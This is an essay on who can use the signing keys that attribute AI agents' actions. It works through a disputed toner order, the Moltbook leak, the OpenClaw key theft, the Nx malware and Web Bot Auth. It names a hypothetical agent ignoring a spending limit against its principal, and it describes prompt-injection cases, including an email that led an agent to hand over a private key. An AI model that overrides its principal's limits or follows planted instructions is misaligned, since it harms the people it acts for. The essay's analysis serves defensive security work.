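# Who should hold the keys that attribute actions to an AI agent

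## What a signature proves about an AI agent's action

A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but in practice nobody can produce a valid one without the secret key. Software publishers, banks and governments have used signatures for decades to tie electronic records to the people and machines that produced them. AI agents now place orders, merge code and send messages for people and companies, and signing each action seems an obvious way to record which agent took it. How reliably such a record identifies the agent depends on who can use the secret key and what else could have led to its use.

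Merkle (1979), in *Protocols for Public Key Cryptosystems*, described an investor on the Riviera who has to get a stock order to a broker in New York within hours. The broker fears that the investor will later disown the order, and the investor needs assurance that the broker cannot invent orders and trade with his money. A signature that only the investor can make, and that the broker can show to a judge, protects them both. In this example the same person wants the stock and signs the order, whereas with an AI agent, a person wants something, a language model decides what to do about it, and software applies the key.

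### Keys, agents and hardware

A signing key is the secret half of a key pair. In Merkle's notation, the signer applies a secret function D to the message m and sends D(m), and the receiver applies the public function E to check that E(D(m)) = m. *Protecting Public Keys and Signature Keys* (Denning, 1983) gives the arithmetic for RSA, a widely used scheme. The signer raises the message to a secret exponent d and keeps the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. The receiver does the same to the signature with a public exponent e. If n = 33, d = 7 and e = 3, the signature on the message 4 is 16, because 4⁷ = 16,384 leaves a remainder of 16. The check succeeds because 16³ = 4,096 leaves a remainder of 4. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work out d, but a real n is commonly 617 digits long, and nobody has published a way to factor a number of that size. Signers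 usually sign a hash of the message, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes, so nobody can move a signature from a $480 order to a $4,800 one.

A bearer token is simpler. It is a secret string that lets anyone who presents it act under an account. Many services that agents connect to use bearer tokens. Usually the service knows the string too, so the token is poor evidence in a dispute between the service and its customer, because either could have produced the record. Denning makes the same point about encryption with a shared key, where the receiver knows the key and could have forged the message. A signature avoids this problem because the verifier, who checks the signature and relies on it, needs only the public key.

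An agent here is a language model that chooses actions, together with the processes it starts. The model only produces text. The scaffolding around it (code, prompts and tool definitions) turns that text into actions, for instance by recognising a request to place an order and calling the supplier's website. The runtime is the software that launches the agent and owns its connections. The operator is the company or person who runs the agent, and can keep the runtime out of the model's reach. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and is often not the operator. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, trace much of the difficulty to the fact that the actor that picks the action, the user who asked for the task, the runtime with the credentials and the service being called can be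 four distinct parties.

Some designs add a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature meant to isolate a program from the owner of the machine it runs on, so that even an administrator cannot read the program's memory. Remote attestation lets a distant verifier check what such a machine has loaded. The hardware reports measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of the loaded software or data, and signs the report with an attestation key that the chip maker's certificates authenticate. The verifier compares the hashes with the ones it expects. Because an attestation is itself a signature, it is open to the same doubts as a signed order.

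### Two kinds of non-repudiation

Security engineers use the term non-repudiation to mean that a party cannot credibly deny an act afterwards. The international standards framework for non-repudiation sets the goal of "irrefutable evidence concerning the occurrence or non-occurrence of a disputed event or action". Roe (2010), in *Cryptography and evidence*, a Cambridge dissertation from 1997, quotes this definition and argues that "irrefutable" can only mean that the evidence still convinces a careful person who has heard both sides. No mathematical proof establishes that two firms agreed on a contract. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, says that the service only supplies evidence for a third party to examine when somebody denies an act, and does not prevent the denial.

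Official definitions differ on how much a signature proves. According to one definition that the US standards agency NIST lists under *digital signature*, "a user cannot deny having sent a message". NIST's glossary entry *non-repudiation* quotes the agency's own signature standard, which refers only to "a specific entity in possession of the private key". Shirey distinguishes technical non-repudiation, the assurance that the matching private key made the signature, from legal non-repudiation, which concerns how well anyone can establish who possessed or controlled that key.

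For agents, Surapani and colleagues distinguish key-holder non-repudiation from intent non-repudiation. The first is evidence that someone able to use a given key signed a given message, which they regard as reliably achievable. The second would be evidence that a person understood and wanted the specific act, which they call an open problem. Suppose a manager signs the instruction "keep the office supplied", a planning agent signs a hand-off to a purchasing agent, and the purchasing agent signs an order for toner. All three signatures are valid, but they don't prove that the manager's instruction covered this order. That depends on what the instruction meant, and a model interpreted it through probabilistic reasoning that leaves no cryptographic record.

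Surapani and colleagues say that more signatures of the same sort will not close that gap. They see two ways to close it: a person can approve each consequential action, or someone can prove formally that the action had to fall within the original instruction. A mandate, which is a statement signed by a person that limits what an agent may do, partly closes the gap. If the manager signs a mandate for "office supplies, at most $500 an order", a $4,800 order clearly violates it, but a $450 order that nobody wanted does not.

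Signatures did not prove intent even before agents used them. Roe argued that a signature is evidence only that it was made; designers then try to ensure that one is made only when the event they care about has happened. *Non-repudiation in the digital environment* (McCullagh and Caelli, 2000) compared this with paper, where a person may repudiate even a genuine signature because of how the other side obtained it, and where a witness watches the signing. A digital signature is checked afterwards, by which time nobody has witnessed the signing. But an agent can put dozens of steps between what a person wants and the signature, many more than when the person typed a code into a card reader.

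Many organisations cannot retrace those steps. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They qualify the figure with "if representative", and such a survey measures what firms believe about their own systems. The failure they describe is a call that has a valid credential and a known sender but cannot be traced to any person's request. They consider it more dangerous than a call with no credential, because it looks legitimate.

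### A signed order for $4,800

For example, a small company might use an agent run by an outside operator to restock its office. A supplier receives an order for $4,800 of printer toner, checks the signature against the public key on file for the agent, finds it valid and ships the toner. When the invoice arrives, the company denies placing the order.

Perhaps an employee asked for the toner and has since left or regrets it, or the accounts department never heard about the request. Roe points out that the people in a dispute need not be the people who took part in the disputed event, so this explanation does not require anyone to be lying.

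Perhaps a thief copied the key and placed the order from another machine, in which case the agent had nothing to do with it.

The agent may have been running normally when it read a web page with planted text that steered it into ordering. This is prompt injection, in which text an agent reads leads it to follow an outsider's instructions. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a case of the confused deputy, an old name for a program that someone uses to exercise authority they don't have themselves. In this case, the company and the supplier are both honest, and the signature is genuine.

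The agent may also have acted against its principal without any outsider's involvement, for example by ignoring a spending limit it had correctly understood. Or the operator, who can use the key, may have created the record without any order from the agent, perhaps to earn a commission or hide a mistake.

The remaining possibility is that an outsider without the key made up the order, which is what signatures exist to exclude. A likelihood ratio shows how far the signature helps with each possibility. It is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the earlier odds between the two explanations by this ratio gives the new odds. The numbers here are invented, including the starting shares, which represent what a neutral person might think after hearing the denial but before anyone checks the signature.

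| Explanation | Share before the check | Chance of a valid signature | Share after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider without the key made up the order | 50% | 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |
| The company wanted the order | 30% | 0.99 | 60% |
| A thief used a copied key | 5% | 0.99 | 10% |
| Planted text misled the agent | 8% | 0.99 | 16% |
| The agent acted against its principal | 2% | 0.90 | 4% |
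| The operator made the record | 5% | 0.99 | 10% |

The signature is about a billion times less likely if the action came from an outsider without the key, which all but rules out that explanation. It barely helps distinguish between the others. The odds that the company wanted the toner, rather than that the agent was misled, were 30 to 8 before the check and an equivalent 60 to 16 after it. All five remaining shares grew only because the outsider was ruled out. The table includes one small difference, based on a guess that an agent acting against its principal might sometimes choose a route that leaves no signature, but the resulting ratio of 1.1 is too small to matter. Different starting shares would produce different final shares without changing these ratios.

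Other evidence can distinguish between explanations when the signature cannot. Suppose a log shows that the agent opened a page with planted instructions just before it ordered, and suppose such a page appears before 90% of misled orders and 0.5% of wanted ones. The page is then 180 times as likely to appear before a misled order as before a wanted one, so the log raises the odds that the agent was misled from 16:60 to 48:1. But if the operator keeps the log and can write anything in it, the log is weak evidence against the explanation that the operator made everything up.

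The supplier may not need to prove everything that happened. Roe suggests that evidence can often establish something weaker but still useful, either that a party's actions were justified at the time or that a particular party has the duty to put things right. A supplier that made every check the contract required can show it was not negligent, whatever happened inside the agent. The contract can settle in advance who pays when doubt remains, and some electronic-signature laws go further by presuming who signed.

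### The stolen-key defence

One of those explanations has a long history as an excuse. In the version that Merkle credits to Saltzer and to Popek and Kline, a signer posts their own secret key in a public place, announces that a thief put it there, and points out that anyone could have made the signature. The signer can then deny every message they ever signed. Roe noted that good physical security can make real thefts rare, but no physical mechanism makes it hard to claim a theft falsely.

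Time stamps are the oldest answer to a signer who disowns a message by claiming the key was lost. In Merkle's example, a witness signs a statement that somebody presented a certain pattern of bits at 12:04:23 on 17 March 1979. The witness need not know what the bits mean or where they came from. If the signer reports that the key went missing yesterday, but the witness stamped the message two months ago, the message is still valid. In Denning's design, the server that distributes public keys adds the stamp, because a dishonest signer or a thief could write in any time they liked. The server signs the time, the signer's name, the public key and the signature together, and it never receives the secret key.

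Time stamps are weakest when the disputed signature is recent. A signer can claim that the theft happened at one o'clock, the signature at two and the discovery at three. Just (1998) encountered the same problem with unnoticed thefts in a doctoral thesis that covers time-stamping both signatures and revocations. Merkle thought the problem tolerable because most people who disown an order do so long after sending it. In the toner example, a stamp helps if the order dates from March and the company complains in June that somebody took the key in May, but not if a thief used the key within minutes of copying it, which software can easily do.

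Revocation is a public notice that a key is no longer valid. Usually a certification authority, the body that vouches for who owns each key, regularly publishes a dated list of revoked certificates. Roe found delays between the theft of a key and its discovery, between the discovery and the next list, and between the list's publication and someone reading it. The stolen key keeps working during all of these delays. A careful verifier can wait for the next list before shipping goods, but in many trades that takes too long. The timing often decides who bears the loss, which gives the parties a motive to lie about what happened first. Revocation can therefore settle few disputes without trustworthy time stamps.

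The signing key can also be kept in protected hardware. Merkle imagined storing it on a single chip in a signet ring that destroys its contents if anyone tries to open it. Losing the key is merely inconvenient, because old signatures can still be checked and the owner can make a new key. Since the key is so well guarded, everyone else may reject claims that it was stolen. Roe describes a smart card that keeps its key secret even from its owner and signs only after a fresh exchange with a revocation server.

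Locking the key inside a card stops a thief from copying it but protects against little else. Roe saw that a malicious program can ask the card to sign the wrong thing without taking the key. Roe proposed putting a display inside the trusted device, which would show a person the data and wait for approval before signing. But people use agents so that a program can request signatures without anyone watching. Even when the key is locked up, a misled agent can still get its order signed, and so can an operator with access to the machine.

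Merkle also considered having the witness sign instead of the signer, who would then have no key to lose or pretend to have lost. But the witness could then forge signatures, through malice or by mistake, and the supposed signer would have no recourse. Merkle preferred a witness who only countersigns. Designers of agent systems now face the same choice. In K-Veritas, for example, which has its own formal definition of agent non-repudiation, an independent service holds the key.

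Merkle accepted that signers can disavow any kind of signature, including ink and wax seals. A signer can always invent a story, so a practical system has to make such stories implausible enough for its purpose. Merkle also expected disavowals to be rare, so that people could investigate each one carefully. Agents weaken both points. A company that wants to disown a toner order can now blame a web page that misled its agent, which is more plausible than blaming a thief. One planted page can also mislead many agents at once, so disavowals may no longer be rare.

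### What happens if the mathematics fails

The analysis so far assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the key. Denning states at the start of the article that the public-key system is assumed to be unbreakable. In the table, this assumption appears as the figure of one in a billion, and the result depends almost entirely on it. If outsiders could make valid signatures at will, the figure would be 1, and the outsider's share would stay at about 50% after the check, as if the order were unsigned.

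This worry stopped being purely theoretical on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies reported them to the US government, have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, but they are hurrying to replace the cryptography they use themselves. They have moved their deadline from several years away to the middle of 2027, with critical systems due earlier.

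The statement names no algorithms, so readers can't tell from it whether any signature scheme is affected, let alone one that a particular agent uses. It does exempt NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Two of these, FIPS 204 and FIPS 205, are signature standards, so an operator setting up keys for agents today can use either.

Old records are harder to protect once a signature scheme is broken. Roe noted that a signature becomes less convincing as cryptanalysis advances, and after a break, a forger can produce an order with any date on it. A time stamp made before the break preserves an earlier signature only if the time stamp's own scheme is still secure. Attestation reports also depend on a secure scheme. An operator who keeps signed orders, time stamps and hardware reports as three separate safeguards may find that they all depend on the same mathematics.

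### Four questions for any arrangement of keys

The toner order suggests what to ask about any system that signs for an agent.

1. Who can use the key? This takes in more than whoever stores it. A program that can request signatures has the use of the key without ever seeing it, and so does an administrator who controls that program.

2. What exactly does the signature cover? It may cover the order alone, or also the time, the mandate, the software that was running and the text that the agent had read. Anything outside the signed data can change afterwards without spoiling the check.

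3. Who could produce a false record? For a stolen key the answer is the thief, and for a key in the operator's hands it is the operator. If a witness signs on the agent's behalf, the witness joins the list.

4. Which denial remains open? If the agent can read its own key, the company can say that somebody copied it. If a chip holds the key and nobody can extract it, the company can still say that a web page misled the agent, and the signature gives the supplier no answer to that.

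## Moltbook and other leaks: credentials the agent can read

The simplest way to sign an agent's actions is to give the agent its own key pair and keep the private key in a file or in memory, where the agent's code can use it without anyone's approval. Many developers don't do even that and instead lend the agent their own tokens. A separate key for each agent has real advantages over borrowed tokens.

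### The case for a key per agent

Revocation is the most practical reason. If the toner agent uses the office manager's token and starts to misbehave, cancelling the token also locks out the manager and every other program that relies on it. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) requires that an operator be able to cancel one agent's identity without ending the principal's session or disturbing the principal's other agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working proposal to the body that publishes internet standards, not a standard.

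A borrowed token also hides who acted, because the supplier's log shows the manager's account whether the manager or the agent placed the order. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists this as one of four recurring faults behind incidents with coding agents. An agent with its own key appears in the log under its own name. Sharif wants separate identities even for two copies of the same agent running at the same time.

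The same name can also follow the agent from one service to another. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that trades on a financial platform and monitors shipments for a supply chain. It uses the same decentralized identifier on both services. This is a name computed from the agent's public key, so no company has to issue it. A hash of the model's weights couldn't distinguish the agent from others running the same model, because every copy of the model has the same hash. An email address has to come from a provider, which works better for people than for software that operators copy and retire within seconds.

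These proposals make strong claims for the resulting signatures. Ramil and colleagues write that any action signed with the agent's private key "creates an incorruptible proof". Sharif defines agent identity as non-repudiable while it is valid, and requires that neither the agent nor its operator can later disavow a signed action.

Ramil and colleagues support their claim with a theorem that an attacker who lacks the agent's private key has a negligible chance of passing as the agent. If the attacker presents the agent's identifier, they need a forged signature, which the signature scheme rules out. If they present their own identifier, the registry returns the attacker's own name. The argument holds only for an attacker who does not have the key. The paper leaves out trusted execution environments (TEEs) so that the design can run on ordinary machines, and it treats the theft of employees'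 credentials as a separate problem. Sharif's draft requires operators to protect keys from theft but lets them keep keys in the agent's memory where less is at stake, even though it lists extracting the key from that memory as a way to forge an action.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that became popular at the end of January 2026. Its agents posted with bearer tokens. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site like ordinary users and within minutes found a misconfigured database that let anyone read and change everything in it. The database held 1.5 million tokens, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages, some of which contained working credentials for other services. With an agent's token, an outsider could post and send messages as that agent. Jameson O'Reilly, an independent researcher, found the same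 fault, and 404 Media reported that anyone could take control of the site's agents.

An outsider who wanted to change an existing post did not even need a token. Wiz confirmed this by editing one. The repairs took about three hours, because each fix left something else open:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports the exposed tokens and email addresses |
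| 23:29 | Moltbook closes the records of agents, owners and administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook closes private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that anyone can still change posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks changes by outsiders |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more exposed records, including 29,000 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook closes the last of them |

Attribution on Moltbook was weak even before anyone found the fault. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. A person could register agents in bulk and post through a script. The site had no way to check whether an AI had written a post, so the name on it identified an account at best.

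Because the database was open, a post from this period under an agent's name may have come from the agent, its owner, a stranger with the agent's token, or a stranger who rewrote it afterwards. The stored record could look the same in every case. An outsider's chance of producing a genuine-looking record was close to 1, compared with one in a billion for the signed toner order, so the record could not help rule out an outsider.

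Wiz concludes that the fault calls into question all posts, votes and reputation scores from the exposure period. Older posts are also in doubt, since anyone could have edited them while the database was open. Later posts may be too, because closing a database does not cancel a token that somebody has already copied, and Wiz's timeline doesn't mention Moltbook replacing the tokens. Nobody could prove from Moltbook's records alone that a particular post came from the account it appears under, though perhaps most did, and Wiz doesn't report that anyone else exploited the fault.

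### Storing only public keys

People who favour agent keys can reply that Moltbook used bearer tokens and kept copies of them. If a service stores only public keys, a thief who reads its whole database gets nothing to sign with. Signatures on the posts would also have exposed any edit to the text.

This holds for a thief who can only read the database. Somebody who can also write to it, as anyone could at Moltbook, might replace an agent's public key with their own and then sign as that agent. The identifiers that Ramil and colleagues propose help because they are computed from the key, so a different key produces a different identifier. A reader would still have to check the identifier and not just the nickname beside it.

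With those precautions, the service is no longer a good place to steal signing keys. The secret halves are on the agents' machines instead.

### A stolen OpenClaw key

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their messaging apps. In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks data stolen by malware, reported that malware had copied a user's OpenClaw files from an infected computer. The files included an access token, the agent's instructions and memory, and the public and private keys that OpenClaw uses to pair devices and sign messages. Anyone with the private key can sign as the victim's device. The key identified the device rather than a particular agent, and Hudson Rock described what a thief could do with it but did not report any actual misuse. Even so, the user lost a signing key without any service being breached.

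The malware collected files by extension and folder name, and contained nothing written for OpenClaw. Alon Gal of Hudson Rock told The Hacker News (2026) that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf program active since 2018.

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) mixes this theft up with a different event. It says that OpenClaw lost private keys in under five minutes to an email containing planted instructions, but cites The Hacker News's story about the malware. The email attack seems to have been a demonstration by Matvey Kukuy, the head of Archestra.AI. According to Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched*, Kukuy emailed planted instructions to an inbox linked to OpenClaw and asked the agent to check the mail, and the agent handed over a private key from the machine.

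A more resistant model could have prevented Kukuy's demonstration, which depended on the model following the instructions in the email. No improvement in the model would have stopped the malware, because it read the files directly.

There is some evidence that models have become harder to trick into revealing secrets. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret by email from an OpenClaw test instance running Claude Opus 4.6. About 2,000 people took part, and all 6,000 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, the success rate per email would be below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence, but they probably weren't, since one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. The agent also had explicit instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email, and an agent that has to act on its mail may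 be easier to mislead. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that any agent will reveal its key to a stranger who emails it.

### The Nx theft

The same exposure exists on developers' computers, where coding agents often use whatever credentials they find. On 26 August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) describes how the malicious package searched each computer for GitHub and npm tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH key pairs, which developers use to log in to other machines. It used AI command-line tools, including Claude and Gemini, to help with the search, then uploaded the results to public GitHub pages.

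GitGuardian (2025), a company that looks for leaked secrets, counted 2,349 distinct credentials in this material. It also counted 1,079 repositories, or project folders, with at least one secret in them. Ganesan gives the source as 1,079 developer machines, and GitGuardian's own summary also refers to 1,079 systems, but one machine could have produced more than one repository, so the number of machines may be lower.

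The malware targeted AI tools on 366 systems, but only 95 of those systems produced the requested list of files. GitGuardian thinks many of the tools refused, and some returned explicit refusals to run what looked like a search for credentials. The malware also had search routines that needed no model, so a refusal did not keep the credentials safe.

On 28 August the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in them. GitHub recorded an event for each repository that became public, and the tokens behind those events were genuine. Anyone reading only those records could easily have concluded that the owners had published their own code.

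The Nx attack is weaker evidence against signing keys than the OpenClaw theft is, because the most common leaked credentials were for GitHub, npm, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI, and GitGuardian doesn't count SSH keys separately. But the malware also looked for SSH private keys, and copying a key file is no harder than copying a token.

### Where agents' credentials are kept

Most available figures concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects language models to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that carries out requests for the agent, and it usually needs a credential for the service it connects to. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) collected 5,205 code repositories and used a language model to read the documentation in each. About 30% did not contain real servers, leaving roughly 3,600.

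Of these servers, 88% needed credentials. About 53% used API keys or access tokens that rarely change, while 8.5% used OAuth, which lets a user delegate limited access without handing over a permanent secret. The model could not classify the credentials of another 26%. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it launches. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes the same practice in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab, where the values often came from a configuration file.

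Skverer's figures describe what the documentation tells people to do, and companies may store credentials more carefully than that. Skverer also works for a company that sells protection for such credentials, and warns that the model probably misjudged some of the servers. Even so, modest errors would not close the gap between 53% and 8.5%.

Skverer had no category for signing keys. In April 2026 Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 of these servers and found that 99.4% had no message signing or cryptographic identity checks. If an operator replaces an API key with a signing key but stores it in the same environment variable, a leak from the service's database no longer exposes the credential, but it remains almost as exposed on the agent's machine.

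Some agents already receive signing keys. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* reports more than 127 OpenClaw skills, or add-ons, that request private keys or passwords. Some request cryptocurrency wallet keys, which are used to sign payments. The running agent then loads these secrets.

People also publish agents' credentials by accident. *The state of secrets sprawl 2026*, a GitGuardian survey that Ganesan cites, found 28.65 million new secrets on public GitHub pages in 2025. Only 24,008 of them were in MCP configuration files, which connect agents to their tools, and 2,117 of those still worked. The survey counts leaks, so it doesn't show how many operators store their credentials safely.

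Better software storage reduces the exposure but doesn't end it. Sambrook and Sovio compare plain files with password vaults and with isolated containers that receive the key only when they start. In all three, at some point the key is in memory that sufficiently privileged software can read. Keeping it out of that memory requires hardware that signs without releasing the key.

### Limiting the damage from a stolen key

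Giving each agent its own key can still be worthwhile even if thieves sometimes copy one. Sharif argues that a thief can impersonate only that one agent, and only until somebody revokes the key. A stolen personal token may give access to everything its owner can reach. Ramil and colleagues add limits signed by the owner, which also bind a thief who has the key. In their example, an agent may trade up to $50,000 for 30 days, and any trade above $10,000 waits about 13 minutes so the owner can cancel it.

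But revocation and waiting periods help only if somebody notices the theft. In the Nx case, about half of the stolen credentials still worked when GitGuardian tested them, even though they had been public. According to Datadog Security Labs, attackers broke into more software projects on 16 September, three weeks after the original theft, using tokens that nobody had replaced.

Ramil and colleagues would also monitor the agent's behaviour. Their example agent normally responds in about 200 milliseconds, and a change of more than 45 milliseconds raises an alarm. This is meant to catch someone secretly swapping the model, though they acknowledge that it would miss a swap with smaller effects. It is a poor way to detect stolen keys, because a thief who places one order from another machine would barely affect a 30-day measurement. The thief could also sign false performance records, because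 the design has the agent sign them with its own key.

These measures can reduce the victim's losses from a theft, but the supplier still can't tell a thief's order from the agent's if the thief's order falls within the mandate and arrives before anyone revokes the key.

### Answers for a key the agent can read

The agent can use the key, and so can the programs it starts, the operator, and usually any malware running under the same user account. An outsider who never sees the key can still use planted text to trick the agent into using it. Anyone who copies the key can use it from any machine.

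The signature covers whatever the agent's code submits for signing. In Sharif's scheme, that includes the details of the action, a number that prevents reuse and a timestamp, but not the web pages the agent had read. As Denning warned, a thief can choose the timestamp, although a supplier can reject an order whose timestamp is far from the current time. Sharif also recommends regularly giving an outside witness a hash of the agent's log, which helps in later disputes.

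Anyone who can use the key could produce a false record, including a thief who copied it months earlier. A service that stores only public keys could not forge the agent's signature, which is a clear improvement on Moltbook.

The company can still deny an action by saying that somebody copied the key, which is easy to believe because ordinary malware now collects such keys along with everything else. The company can also say that planted text misled the agent. Sharif puts that problem outside the framework, which would record the resulting action and authorise it if it fell within the agent's policy. The draft also concedes that a compromised agent or a dishonest operator can sign false statements that pass every cryptographic check. A key in the agent's memory therefore cannot meet the draft's requirement that nobody can disavow a signed action.

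## Web Bot Auth: the agent's provider signs its web requests

The agent's provider, the company that runs the agent or its browser as an online service, can keep the signing key on its own machines and sign the agent's requests as they go out. Malware on a user's computer then can't copy the key from there. Web Bot Auth is a protocol for signing web requests this way. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the protocol in a draft that a working group of the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, adopted on 1 September 2026. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

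The protocol began as a way to get honest agents past websites' defences against bots. A program can put any name it likes in the User-Agent header, the line that identifies the browser, so the name proves nothing. Network addresses are little better, because cloud companies rent the same ones to one customer after another. Giving each website its own bearer token would work for a few partners but not for the whole web. A signature solves this problem well, and it may also help a supplier prove who ordered the toner, depending on the details.

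### How the protocol works

1. The provider makes a key pair and publishes the public key in a key directory, a file at a fixed address on its own website.

2. When the agent opens a page or submits a form, the provider's software signs parts of the request. It adds three headers, which are lines of information sent ahead of the content. One holds the signature, one lists what the signature covers, and one gives the provider's web address.

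3. The website fetches the directory from that address, picks out the right key and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the directory, so it can check most later requests without fetching anything.

4. The website decides what to do with the request. A valid signature does not oblige it to let the agent in.

The provider's address serves as the agent's identity. Anyone can write "chatgpt.com" in a header, so a website can't rely on the address until it finds a key there that verifies the request. A provider can replace its keys and websites will still recognise it, because they identify it by its address.

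In the draft, "agent" means the program that sends the request, such as a browser, not the language model directing it. This program needs access to the key when it sends a request. Meunier and Major do not say whether the model may also read the key, so that depends on how each provider builds its service.

They give a sample request for a page at origin.example.com, with these values in the added headers:

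| Part | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | abc== | The signature, shortened for the example |
| Covered parts | @authority, signature-agent | The website's address and the provider's address |
| created | 1700000000 | Signed on 14 November 2023 at 22:13:20 UTC |
| expires | 1700011111 | Valid until 01:18:31 the next day |
| keyid | ba3e64== | A hash of the public key, to find it in the directory |
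| tag | web-bot-auth | The protocol in use |
| Signature-Agent | https://signer.example.com | The provider's address |

The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970, and the signature is valid for just over three hours. It covers both addresses, the times, the keyid and the tag. It doesn't cover which page the agent asked for, so it would also be valid on a request for any other page on the same website.

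### What a valid signature proves

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that a holder of a key published at the provider's address signed the covered parts of the request. This provides non-repudiation only for the key holder. They state that the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The protocol does not authenticate users or define how a person delegates a task to an agent.

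The address also doesn't show whether its owner is honest. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key, sign every request correctly and move to a new domain a week later. The protocol doesn't prevent this because Meunier and Major designed it for honest clients that want websites to recognise them across visits. In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (2026) compares the result to knowing who is at the door but not whether to open it.

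### What the signature leaves out

The smallest signature the draft allows covers only the website the request is sent to. Meunier and Major warn that anyone who sees one such request can reuse its signature at the same website, with a different page or different content, until it expires. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the website itself and any company that filters its traffic are best placed to see these requests.

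Agents can sign more than the minimum. The signature on the ChatGPT agent request that Willison recorded in August 2025 also covered the page and the method, which distinguishes reading a page from submitting a form. The signature expired after an hour and included a nonce, a random value meant for a single use. It did not cover the body of the request, which carries the content of a form.

An online order usually travels in the body of a web request. If the toner agent submits its order to the supplier's checkout page with a signature like the one Willison recorded, the signature shows that ChatGPT's agent submitted something to that page within a certain hour. But the signature doesn't cover the body, so it would be equally valid for an order of $480 or $4,800. The supplier could change the amount in its own records and still produce a genuine signature. An agent can make such a change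 detectable by adding a hash of the body, called a Content-Digest, and signing that too. The draft doesn't recommend this or any other step specifically for orders.

Meunier and Major have practical reasons for requiring signatures to cover so little. Most automated requests only read pages and have no body. For those that do have one, a compulsory hash would force agents to hold the whole body in memory instead of sending it piece by piece. A signature over the full web address can fail if a server along the way reorders part of the address. Signing each request separately also uses more bandwidth, because a connection can send a repeated header once and then refer back to it, but they do not accept this saving as a reason for broad signatures.

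They also leave most of the protection against replay, the reuse of a signed request, to websites. They recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. *Web Bot Auth*, Cloudflare's guide for bot operators, suggests that a minute is often enough. A nonce lets a website reject a second use, but only if the website records every nonce and checks new ones against that record across all its servers. The March version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (2026), told agents to include a nonce, but the September draft adds no such requirement. If a supplier receives the same signed order twice and keeps no record of nonces, it can't tell from the signatures whether the agent ordered twice or somebody repeated the request.

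Sometimes the order will have no signature, because a website may save work by checking one signature at the start of a visit and then issuing a session credential for later requests. That credential is a bearer token, so anyone who steals it can place an order during the visit.

### One key for many customers

Even a signature over the whole order may not identify the customer. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that Cloudflare's "signed agents" generally take instructions from end users, while the platform signs the requests. ChatGPT's agent is one of them, and each of its signed requests points to chatgpt.com, whichever customer gave the instruction.

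Amazon's AgentCore Browser is a cloud browser that companies rent for their agents. In its public preview, it used one service key for all customers, according to Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025). Amazon planned to give each customer its own key, which would distinguish one company from another but not identify individual users.

Privacy is the main argument for this arrangement. If each person had their own key, a pharmacy and a newspaper could compare records and find that the same person had visited both. The March draft prohibited keys tied to a specific human. The September draft drops the prohibition but still warns that such keys expose personal information and make tracking possible.

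The signature gives the toner supplier good evidence of which service sent the order, but not of which customer the service was acting for. The supplier will probably link the order to the company through the account the agent logged in to. That login usually relies on a password or a bearer token, so the evidence of which customer sent the order is no better than it was without the signature.

Cloudflare acknowledges this problem in *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), which describes agents acting for millions of people through intermediaries that hide the individual user from the website. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a "Hashed User ID" now lets websites act on a single account behind a shared agent. This should help a website deal with one abusive account. But to settle a dispute over an order, someone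 would still have to connect the identifier to a customer, and the provider is the obvious party to do it.

A request can also carry two signatures. In an example from Meunier and Major, Alice's agent signs a request and passes it to a remote browser, which signs both the request and the agent's signature. The website can see that the browser forwarded something Alice's agent had signed, but cannot tell whether the agent authorised the browser to act for it. Other designs, including Agent Authenticator and InterSAGE, tie a signature to one agent and one mandate.

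### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* says that the company's cloud browser signs its outgoing requests, and that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN Security and Vercel check the signatures automatically. These four companies protect or host many websites, so a small supplier may benefit from these checks without installing anything.

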